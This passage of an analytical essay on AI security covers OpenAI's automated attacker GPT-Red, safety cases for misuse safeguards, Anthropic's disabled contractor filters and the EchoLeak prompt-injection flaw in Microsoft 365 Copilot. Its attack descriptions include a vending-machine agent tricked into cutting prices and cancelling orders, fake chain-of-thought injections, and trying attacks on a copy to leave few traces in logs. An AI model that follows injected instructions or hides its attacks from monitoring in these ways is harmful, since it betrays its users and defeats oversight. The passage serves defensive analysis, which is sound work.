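OpenAI then retrains the agent, concentrating on attacks that currently succeed. It also studies the record of each attack for ways to improve its monitors, the safety instructions it gives the model and the restrictions around the model. Monitors are important because OpenAI can update them quickly to block a new attack. In December 2025, after the discovery of a new class of attacks, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model and stronger safeguards.

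Most of the loop is repeated testing of a released product. OpenAI says it can also use the loop to reproduce techniques it sees real attackers use and change the defences in response, which is monitoring in the full sense. It says its automated attacker found strategies that did not appear in its human red teaming or in outside reports. These claims all come from OpenAI, which gives no attack success rates from before or after the update. The company also says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

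In November 2025 OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. That is somewhat reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many attacks OpenAI's monitoring would have detected.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a stronger automated attacker that it had trained together with a varied group of defending models (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they could not succeed by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks.

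OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios that differed from those used in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues described in October 2025, people had outperformed the software. Automated attackers seem to have improved a lot, although the two results come from different tests, and the gap between GPT-Red and the human testers may partly reflect how many attempts each made.

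GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It tested attacks in a simulation, then used the successful ones against the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said that new safeguards were being tested. An attacker who can build a good copy of a system could likewise test attacks on the copy, leaving few failed attempts in the real system's logs.

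OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the company's own tests, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On the hardest of its direct prompt injection tests, the model failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI says the training did not make the model less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

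### Known attacks and new ones

A model trained against GPT-Red should be good at resisting GPT-Red. The 0.05% figure shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker that uses different methods. A failure rate that is low against one attacker can be high against a better one, as Kurakin and colleagues found when Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself.

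The figure also applies only to a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 39%.

OpenAI tested its models in scenarios that it had kept out of training, so the models had not simply memorised particular emails or web pages. But these scenarios used the same attacker, which is an easier test than facing a new one. OpenAI also reports that "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, a class that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew about this attack, and some attempts may still succeed.

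I think retraining against known attacks is worth doing because attackers reuse what works. The jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues caught across several accounts were variants of one another, and phishers have used some of their tricks for decades. Blocking old attacks forces attackers to invent new ones, which takes time and skill, but monitoring is still needed to catch those new attacks.

A better test of the loop would keep one group of attackers out of the training entirely and have them attack the model before and after each update. If their success rate fell too, the training would have taught the model something more general. The company could also record how long each new attack worked on the live product before anyone noticed it, and how long the repair took. OpenAI's account of the Atlas loop gives neither figure.

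## Arguing that a defence is good enough

Suppose the fastest tester took 30 hours to break a filter, and monitoring has found no successful attacks since the product's release. These two facts aren't enough to decide whether the company should keep the product running. Thirty hours of work would deter a prankster, but not someone who has been planning an attack for a year. Comparing the filter's cost with the losses it prevents isn't enough either, because a filter can save far more than it costs and still leave the product too dangerous to sell.

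A safety case connects the evidence to the decision. The company starts with the claim it wants to defend, for example that its assistant adds less than $10 million a year to the expected damage from misuse, and breaks it into smaller claims until it has evidence for each one. A list of test scores leaves out the steps in between, such as the assumption that the testers were at least as skilled as the attackers. In a safety case the company has to write that assumption down, so critics can challenge it and the company knows which conclusions to withdraw if it is false.

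### Five steps from the UK

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describe how a developer can build such an argument in five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, and against which attackers. For example, a rule against cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer then lists the safeguards, including filters that limit what users can get from the system, bans that keep people out of it, and maintenance that keeps the filters and bans effective.

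The third step is to gather evidence, for instance from red teams, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders collect or check some of it. Because new jailbreaks will appear, the developer also plans regular retests. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, writes down its reasoning, and shows it to outsiders who can criticise it.

The last step is the hardest, and the five steps don't include a rule for how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the problem as deciding what developers should measure and what value they should accept for a given level of risk.

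### An imaginary developer makes its case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the institute, presents a safety case for an imaginary company. Without safeguards, the company's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the company can't argue that the assistant is harmless and has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

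The top claim is that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold T, which could be measured in deaths or money lost per year. Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant can add as much risk as T only by helping novices along one known route to harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The second is that the risk stays below T as long as the safeguards remain in place and the company follows its own procedures. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place.

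Most of the work goes into the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of the route, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. Testers may reword the requests and attempt them in any order. The company grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. It then draws a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had got the assistant to fulfil after each hour of work.

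These curves contain more information than the time of the first success alone. One tester might work for 40 hours without success, then find a universal jailbreak and use it to get every request answered that afternoon. Another might succeed in the first hour but need another two hours for each new request. The second tester looks more dangerous on the first day but much less dangerous after a month.

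The company tests account bans separately. If it banned its testers, they would spend much of their time opening accounts, and the results would vary a lot. So in the main test, it only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To determine how large the penalty should be, a second red team tries to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal for testers to try.

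The company also has to test its repairs realistically. In the live product, it retrains its filters every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas a real novice would probably benefit from no more than three answers a day. During the test, the company therefore also updates the filters whenever a tester has obtained three answers.

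To complete the argument, the company promises not to release the assistant if the estimated risk is above T, and to keep its red team working after release. It also promises that if the estimate starts rising towards T, it will improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

### Turning effort into risk

To compare the testers' effort with T, the company needs a model of the attackers. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as:

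R = a × D × (average of p(t) over all attempts)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, t is the time an attacker spends, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The company calculates R once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the "uplift", U, which is the risk the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded one, but this must be a misprint.)

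The company gets the curve for the guarded assistant by stretching the curve for the unguarded one:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. The red team provides E(r), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards r times. The attacker gets the same answers and has the same chance of success, but later.

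The numbers in this example are invented. A novice makes two requests a day to an unguarded assistant, so each takes half a day. Testers need an extra day to get each request past the filters. The company would have banned them after every ten requests, and opening a new account takes five days, which adds another half day per request. Each request therefore takes two days instead of half a day, so attackers progress at a quarter of the speed and p_guarded(t) = p_unguarded(t/4).

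Suppose the chance that an attempt succeeds after t months is 0.1% × t² with an unguarded assistant and 0.001% × t² without any assistant. Suppose also that there are 100 attempts a year, most of them short.

| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, unguarded | Chance of success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
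| 4 months | 15 | 0.016% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 0.144% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.0104 | 1.04 | 0.065 |

If each success causes $100 million of damage, the expected damage is about $1 million a year without the assistant, $104 million with an unguarded assistant and $6.5 million with the guarded one. The guarded assistant's uplift is therefore about $5.5 million, so the company may release it if T is $10 million. The five most patient attackers account for nearly 70% of the remaining expected damage.

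The result depends on seemingly minor evidence about how quickly attackers can open new accounts. If they could do so instantly, each request would take a day and a half, and the uplift would be $10.5 million. The company would then need better filters before it could release the assistant.

The formula can also give a negative uplift if taken literally. This happens when the filters are very strong, because the calculation has attackers keep struggling with the filters when they would do better to ignore the assistant. A careful company would never use a chance of success lower than an attacker's chance without the assistant.

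### When a universal jailbreak spreads

A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy reduces E(r) to almost nothing. The risk then rises towards the level for an unguarded assistant, but not immediately, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. In a simulation using their own example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. They conclude that responding within one month is fast enough in their example.

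The three months have to cover noticing the jailbreak as well as fixing it. The company promises to act within a month of identifying the rising risk, so it has at most two months to notice. It may take longer to notice if people share the jailbreak privately and the filters don't detect it.

Taking a month to fix the jailbreak would be too slow in the invented example. Someone who begins a one-month attempt just after the jailbreak appears is 16 times as likely to succeed as before, and most attempts are this short. The uplift, expressed as a yearly rate, passes $10 million after about two weeks and reaches $18.6 million after a month. If nobody fixes the jailbreak, the uplift reaches $103 million after a year.

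Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't remove the answers that attackers already have. Clymer and colleagues' simulation doesn't show this effect because the jailbreak stays in place throughout. Suppose the company in the invented example fixes the jailbreak after one month. Someone in the middle of a year-long attempt has still made a month's progress in that time instead of about a week's. The uplift stays above $10 million for about three more months. The jailbreak adds about $4 million of expected damage in total, nearly 90% of it after the repair. The company could reduce this damage by searching its logs for people who used the jailbreak and reporting the most dangerous ones to the police.

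The approach works only for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues say that if an attacker could cause a disaster within days, a month would be too long, and they leave such cases to future work. Prompt injection usually does harm much faster than that. An email assistant can forward a confidential contract in seconds, so repairing the filter within a month would not protect the first victims. The assistant's makers would have to base their argument on limits to what it can do.

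### Requests, testers and guesses

The set of requests has to resemble what attackers would ask. Clymer and colleagues want the company to hide it from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the filters to those requests. If some of the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the company uses safer substitutes and has to show that its safeguards block them as thoroughly as the real ones.

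The evidence that the requests are representative comes from expert judgement, which may be adequate for a weapon that people can make in only a few ways. Cyberattacks can take many more forms, so for them Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that closely resemble harmless programming, on the theory that anyone who can't get help with these tasks can't get help with the rest. The company could check this by having the red team attempt some tasks that the experts left out.

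The testers must be at least as capable as the attackers. In the example, the company hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them for success and makes sure they own no shares in it. The testers may buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a criminal could. They also see a score for each answer, which a real attacker would not see.

These precautions are good and probably make the average tester better than the average novice, but a novice can copy the best attacker's method. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, which stops being true once someone posts a working jailbreak. A red team can easily miss such a jailbreak, as Anthropic's paid testers did with one version of its filters.

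The hardest inputs to justify are the experts' estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they will do. Nobody has good records of secret attempts to build weapons. In the invented example, doubling either the number of attempts or the damage per success raises the uplift from $5.5 million to $10.9 million, which reverses the decision.

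Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and recommend choosing numbers that overstate the risk. But these overstatements multiply. If the company doubles its figures for the number of attempts, the chances of success and the damage, its risk estimate becomes eight times as high. It might then withhold a useful product unnecessarily, or people might stop taking its warnings seriously.

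The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards. The number of attempts and the damage per success affect every option equally, so the company can work out whether stricter identity checks would reduce the uplift more than a better filter, even if its experts are wrong about both estimates by a factor of ten. The company does need both estimates to decide whether to release the product.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

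The tested safeguards also have to match the live ones. In the example, the only difference is that the company updates its filters more often during the test. The company claims the safeguards will stay in place because its procedures require it and no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove them, but someone inside the company can also switch them off.

Anthropic has published several arguments that its safeguards are sufficient. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's safeguards met its own standard for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that standard mainly concerns attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise, much like the novices in the example. In February 2026 Anthropic published the first of a series of Risk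 Reports, which examine its models' capabilities together with their safeguards. It expects to publish one every three to six months.

The August 2026 report revealed that the filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received warnings. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those companies could not have screened out dangerous people.

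Anthropic had a Claude model search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

That is fairly reassuring, but less so for the red-teaming conversations, which made up about 378 of those flagged. If the 30 came from this group, misuse could still make up as much as about a tenth of it, by the rule of three. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot there, because a red teamer's job is to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of these companies.

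The February report did not cover the contractor platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low, up from very low, and thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. A planted attack sent through a contractor's account would have exposed the gap on the first day, but more hours of red teaming would not have, because the testers were attacking filters that worked.

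The correction shows a benefit of publishing an argument, because readers can see which assumption failed. But the argument about chemical and biological weapons could be easier to check. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that the August report sets it out less formally than its argument about misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

Even a formal argument can omit dangers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the misalignment argument covers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe and treats that list as sufficient. He thinks good answers to those eight are weak evidence about unlisted dangers, because Anthropic prepared its defences with the eight in mind. The imaginary company hides its test requests from the people who build its filters for much the same reason.

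Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that the company has missed or played down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on the risk from automated research, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. The review did not cover the weapons filters. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The Next Web reports that the trust did not request one for the August report.

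### What developers commit to

Unlike a Risk Report, which describes one period, a company's safety framework sets out what it will do in future. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, such as whether the developer defines how much risk it will accept. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

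The frameworks lacked most of what the imaginary company needs for its argument. None defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, so none contained anything like T. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

No framework proved that its safeguards against misuse met the developer's own requirements. The highest score on this criterion was 25%, which six developers received. Some of them promised to test their safeguards but didn't explain in advance why passing the tests would make the risk acceptable.

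No developer scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A developer could meet that target by testing with weak attacks, so a better target would be a minimum number of hours of skilled work that the safeguards must withstand, provided the developer also said how skilled the testers must be.

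Another weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. If a rival already offers an equally capable unguarded model, one more may add little risk. But if several companies reason this way, each can truthfully report a small uplift even though the total risk is large. The example has the same problem if the company assumes that attackers in the "world without the assistant" can use a rival's model.

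Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so the scores don't reflect how good a developer's private tests were or whether it kept its promises. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, from before the Risk Reports began. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had also helped G42, one of the 12 developers, write its framework.

Outsiders could help determine whether the safeguards are better than the frameworks suggest. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify that their safeguards against misuse were sufficient, and both reserved the right to decide whether to use it.

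## Accountability: who answers when a defence fails

When a defence fails, different people may be responsible, accountable and liable for it. The responsible party maintains the defence, the accountable party has to explain the defence and its failures to someone who can impose consequences, and the liable party pays for the damage. Suppose a supplier's filter misses a malicious email, and a law firm's AI assistant then leaks a client's documents. The supplier's engineer, who updates the filter every week, was responsible for it, the firm's partners have to explain the leak to the client, and an insurer may pay.

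Paying for a failure and explaining it are separate obligations. An insurer can settle a claim without anyone finding out why an email filter missed an attack, and a supplier can publish a full explanation but pay nothing because its contract excludes such losses.

### Six attack points and nobody in charge

Gupta and Dasgupta divide the work by attack point, the place where an attacker can interfere with a system. Their table, slightly reworded here, lists a defence and a profession for each point.

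| Attack point | Defence | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Preprocessing | System and software developers |
| Sensors and other devices | Testing for reliability | Operations engineers |
| Communication channel | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security |
| Operating system | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security |
| Structure of the model | Formal methods | Data scientists |
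| Adaptive attack | Regular updates and continued learning | Data scientists and network staff |

This is a reasonable list of skills, since a data scientist can look for a backdoor in a model but is the wrong person to secure a server. But the table assigns only responsibility, with no row for the person who decides whether the system is safe enough to run, switches it off after an attack or tells the customers. It also doesn't help when one company makes the model, another builds the product and a third uses it, because everyone in the table could work for the same company.

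In the row on adaptive attacks, data scientists, who would update the model, share responsibility with network staff, who would look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Each group could assume that the other had noticed an attack. Gupta and Dasgupta call for joint planning among the professions, but they don't say who should coordinate it.

They also leave out poisoning because, they say, it happens during training and so isn't an attack on a deployed system. That reasoning doesn't apply to systems that keep learning after release, such as Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to poison while it was in use.

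An attack on an email assistant can involve several teams' responsibilities. A malicious message arrives as input, the model misreads it, and private data leaves through a communication channel. The developers, data scientists and network staff could each pass their own tests and the attack could still work, because nobody had tested the whole path. A company could fix this by making one person accountable for the whole path, with the authority to close it.

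### The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, can search a user's emails, files and chats. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the startup Aim Security found a way to make Copilot disclose private data. The attacker only had to send the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the user didn't have to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

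Copilot had defences against this kind of attack. Microsoft says in its security documentation that classifiers detect and block prompt injection at several layers, that users must start or approve any action that could send content out, and that it has removed unnecessary ways for data to leave. Copilot can also read only what its user is allowed to read. The documentation is undated, so some of these measures may be newer than the flaw. But Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed.

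Aim found the flaw in January 2025, after about three months of studying how Copilot worked, and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, then found related problems in May. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix, and said one reason was that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Such delays are likely when each team looks after its own part of a system, but the only evidence for this explanation is the account of one outsider with a security business to promote.

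Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the company's advisory said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence any had been attacked, which is consistent with Microsoft's account.

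CVE, the programme that issued the identifier, gives a unique number to each publicly disclosed security flaw. Its official record, copied in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), describes this flaw in one sentence, as an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record omits how long the flaw existed, which defences failed and how Microsoft looked for victims.

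Microsoft issued the number itself and scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft assumed that an attacker could reach beyond the flawed component and tamper with some data. So Microsoft doesn't seem to have played down the severity, even though it was scoring a flaw in its own product.

The record also lists exploitation as "none". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made that entry three days after publication, and it means that the agency knew of no attack. Gruss said the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from, so a victim would have had little reason to report anything. Microsoft may have searched its logs thoroughly, but outsiders can't judge its assurance without knowing what it searched for.

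### What the model maker, Microsoft and the customer owed

The weakness began with the model, and Gruss attributes it to agents handling trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process", a problem that every widely used language model shares. A model maker that can't remove such a weakness should at least tell product makers about it, give them test results for realistic attacks, and warn them when an update might change those results. The model maker can't know which mailboxes and files a product will connect to the model.

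Microsoft made that connection, hosted the service and was the only party able to repair it, so it bore the most responsibility. It had to test the whole path from incoming email to outgoing data, fix any flaws quickly and explain the failure to its customers. A known weakness in the model does little to excuse a company that chose to give the model access to private mail. Microsoft (2025) largely accepts this in a description of its defences published the month after the disclosure. It says some injections may get past its filters, so it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm. By that standard, EchoLeak was a failure of the design as well as the filters.

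The customers could not see or repair the flaw, but they could decide how much data Copilot could reach. Microsoft lets administrators restrict access to certain sites and label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarise them. A company that had let every employee open its payroll files would have lost more in an attack than a careful one. But it is unfair to expect customers to change a default setting because of a danger that the supplier knows about and they don't.

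Customers also owe explanations to other people, such as the clients whose emails are in the mailbox. If an attacker had used EchoLeak to steal personal data, European law would normally have required the customer to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach. The customer could have done so only if Microsoft had noticed the theft and told them.

Responsibility is much harder to trace when a product has more suppliers. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop, that the CVE programme generally lets a product's owner decide what counts as a flaw in it. But one organisation may own the original model, another the version adapted for a product, and a third the training method. Microsoft was the obvious owner of Copilot, but a small company that adapts a free model and runs it on a rented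 server might have trouble finding anyone upstream who will respond.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the most explicit legal duty to defend against adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidential data.

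Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't say how strong the attacker in a test should be. A company might therefore test a filter against a fixed list of old attacks and claim to have complied. A regulator could reject this as inadequate, but the company could dispute that decision because the article requires measures against attacks only "where appropriate".

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance while it is in use. This covers monitoring for attacks but doesn't mention attackers, so a provider could concentrate on ordinary drift. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

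An incident counts as serious only if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A flaw that researchers find before anyone exploits it, as with EchoLeak, would normally not count, so the authorities would hear only about successful attacks that someone noticed.

These duties won't have much effect for some time. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before these dates generally fall under the duties only if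 their makers significantly change the design. For example, a company could sell a tool for ranking job applicants in 2027 and never have to meet Article 15 if it makes no significant design changes.

The postponement covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 15 is in that chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter but also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before the same dates.

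Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Makers of these models must conduct and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties are aimed at large-scale harm and don't require anyone to test how a particular office assistant could leak a contract.

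An ordinary email assistant isn't a high-risk system, so a product like Copilot would usually fall outside Articles 15, 72 and 73 even without the delay. But if an employer turned a general assistant into a tool for rejecting job applicants, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of Article 15, including defending a model it had never tested and couldn't retrain.

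The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard will be presumed to have met the corresponding legal duty. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by April 2025, but their standard on AI cybersecurity was still a draft at the end of that year. The late standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement.

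ETSI, another European standards body, published a specification for AI security in April 2025. It assigns separate duties to developers, system operators and the people who control the data, and it covers testing and monitoring after release. This is closer to a full division of responsibility than Gupta and Dasgupta's table. But it sets no minimum resistance to attack, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

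### Who pays

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) examined how existing American law would treat several attacks from the research literature. They found that the law was clearer about attackers than about defenders. An attacker may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by altering a cheque so that a bank's software reads a higher amount, or by poisoning medical data so that a model recommends the wrong doses. The bank's or hospital's duty to prevent the attack is much less certain.

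Their example of an uncertain case is a consumer drone that injures someone after an adversarial example fools its camera system. The manufacturer took a model from academic researchers, converted it with free software and ran it on a rented cloud service. To decide whether the manufacturer was negligent, a court would compare its precautions with normal industry practice, but the industry had none for resisting adversarial examples. The court might also struggle to identify which component had failed. American courts have generally not held software makers liable for ordinary hacking.

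Five years later, Musser and colleagues found that courts had hardly begun to settle such questions, even for traditional software. Contracts often disclaim any promise of security. Plaintiffs in many negligence cases can't recover purely financial losses, and federal courts dismiss cases unless the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. As a result, judges almost never rule on whether a company's security was good enough, and no clear standard develops. EchoLeak would probably not have led to such a ruling, because it had no known victims.

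The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, could also hold companies accountable. It has brought many cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data, although its authority to do so is disputed. Musser and colleagues suggest that it could also accuse a company of deception for exaggerating a model's robustness. This gives companies a reason to be honest about their filters, but they can also avoid the accusation by saying nothing specific about them.

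Kumar and colleagues expected the EU to publish a framework on liability by mid-2019. The main result, a revised product liability directive, came much later and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data without proving negligence. Leaking data does not destroy it, so a company whose contracts reached a competitor would still have to rely on its agreement with the supplier.

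### State rules and independent audits

The United States has no national law comparable to the AI Act, but some states have started to regulate the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against those risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 is about such audits.

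An audit of a developer's compliance with its own framework would cover the adversarial defences that the framework promises. These usually include filters that block help with biological or chemical weapons. The audit would probably not cover an assistant that leaks one company's email, because rules on catastrophic risk are about mass casualties and enormous financial losses.

Even for the weapons filters, an audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor has to do. An auditor who reads the developer's records could confirm that it ran the tests it had promised. To find out whether those tests were any good, the auditor would have to attack the filters, which takes different skills and much more money. If a framework promises only "regular red teaming", a developer could hire a weak red team and pass the audit. A safety case would give the auditor more to check, since it sets out why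 the developer thinks the tests are sufficient.

### Logs that an investigator can use

Kumar and colleagues complained in 2018 that engineers didn't build machine-learning systems with forensic investigation in mind. The group wanted systems that raise an alarm during an attack and keep suitable logs, along with written plans for responding and recovering. Without such logs, nobody can identify the attacker or work out which component failed.

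Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for up to 180 days on the standard plan and up to a year on the premium one, with an option to extend this to ten years. If the same limits applied in June 2025, a standard customer who read about EchoLeak on the day of publication could have searched back to mid-December 2024. That search would have covered the five months between the flaw's discovery and its repair, but not any attacks before mid-December.

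Logs need to be detailed as well as kept for long enough. To investigate a prompt injection, someone needs to know which email the assistant read, what it did next and where the data went. If the logs showed only that a user asked for a summary and received one, the attack would look like normal use. The company could check its logs by staging an attack on a test account and giving the logs to an investigator who doesn't know what happened.

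There is some evidence that old records help investigations. When Anthropic discovered that its weapons filters had been off for its contractors, it could search the stored conversations for misuse instead of guessing whether any had occurred. But this is a single favourable example, in which a company searched its own records with its own model, and neither Kumar and colleagues nor Musser and colleagues compare investigations with and without better logs.

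Detailed logs also give attackers more private data to steal. Kumar and colleagues also raise a concern about civil liberties, since the person evading a system may be a dissident hiding from a government's facial recognition. Forensic logs would help that government find the dissident.

### Shared incident records

A company that sees a new attack could warn others before it reaches them. Musser and colleagues found that this rarely happened. Workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges but no suitable network existed.

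The public collections contained almost no such attacks. In September 2022 the AI Incident Database labelled only four incidents as deliberate or expected. One was clearly poisoning, another concerned the security of a blockchain, and a third was a fake video made to warn people about fake videos. Only one of the 15 case studies on MITRE's list resembled both a real attack and a type that researchers had studied. In that case, users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages.

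These numbers may be small more because incidents go unreported than because systems are safe. The AI Incident Database relied on public reports, and companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. Musser and colleagues therefore recommend a trusted forum where members can share incidents in confidence. This seems worth trying, although they give no evidence that such a forum has prevented attacks on machine-learning systems. Their participants wanted to receive information, but that doesn't show they would share their own.

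A forum of large companies would also leave out people harmed by the companies' products. It might improve defences considerably while doing nothing for accountability, because members would be explaining their failures to other members, who can't punish them.

### Numbers for flaws in models

CVE identifiers let everyone refer to the same flaw by the same number. Their use for machine learning has grown from almost nothing. In September 2022 Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a model. The flaw let attackers copy a commercial spam filter and practise attacks on the copy.

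Online service companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed, since customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024) announced that the company would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Under the CVE programme's new rules, which encouraged this, companies "should" disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm. Without that change, EchoLeak might have had no official record.

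The number let journalists and government agencies refer to the same flaw, and it let the National Vulnerability Database publish a second assessment of the flaw's severity. The software company Red Hat also used it to record that its own product was not affected. But only Microsoft could repair Copilot, so none of this shows that the number made anyone safer.

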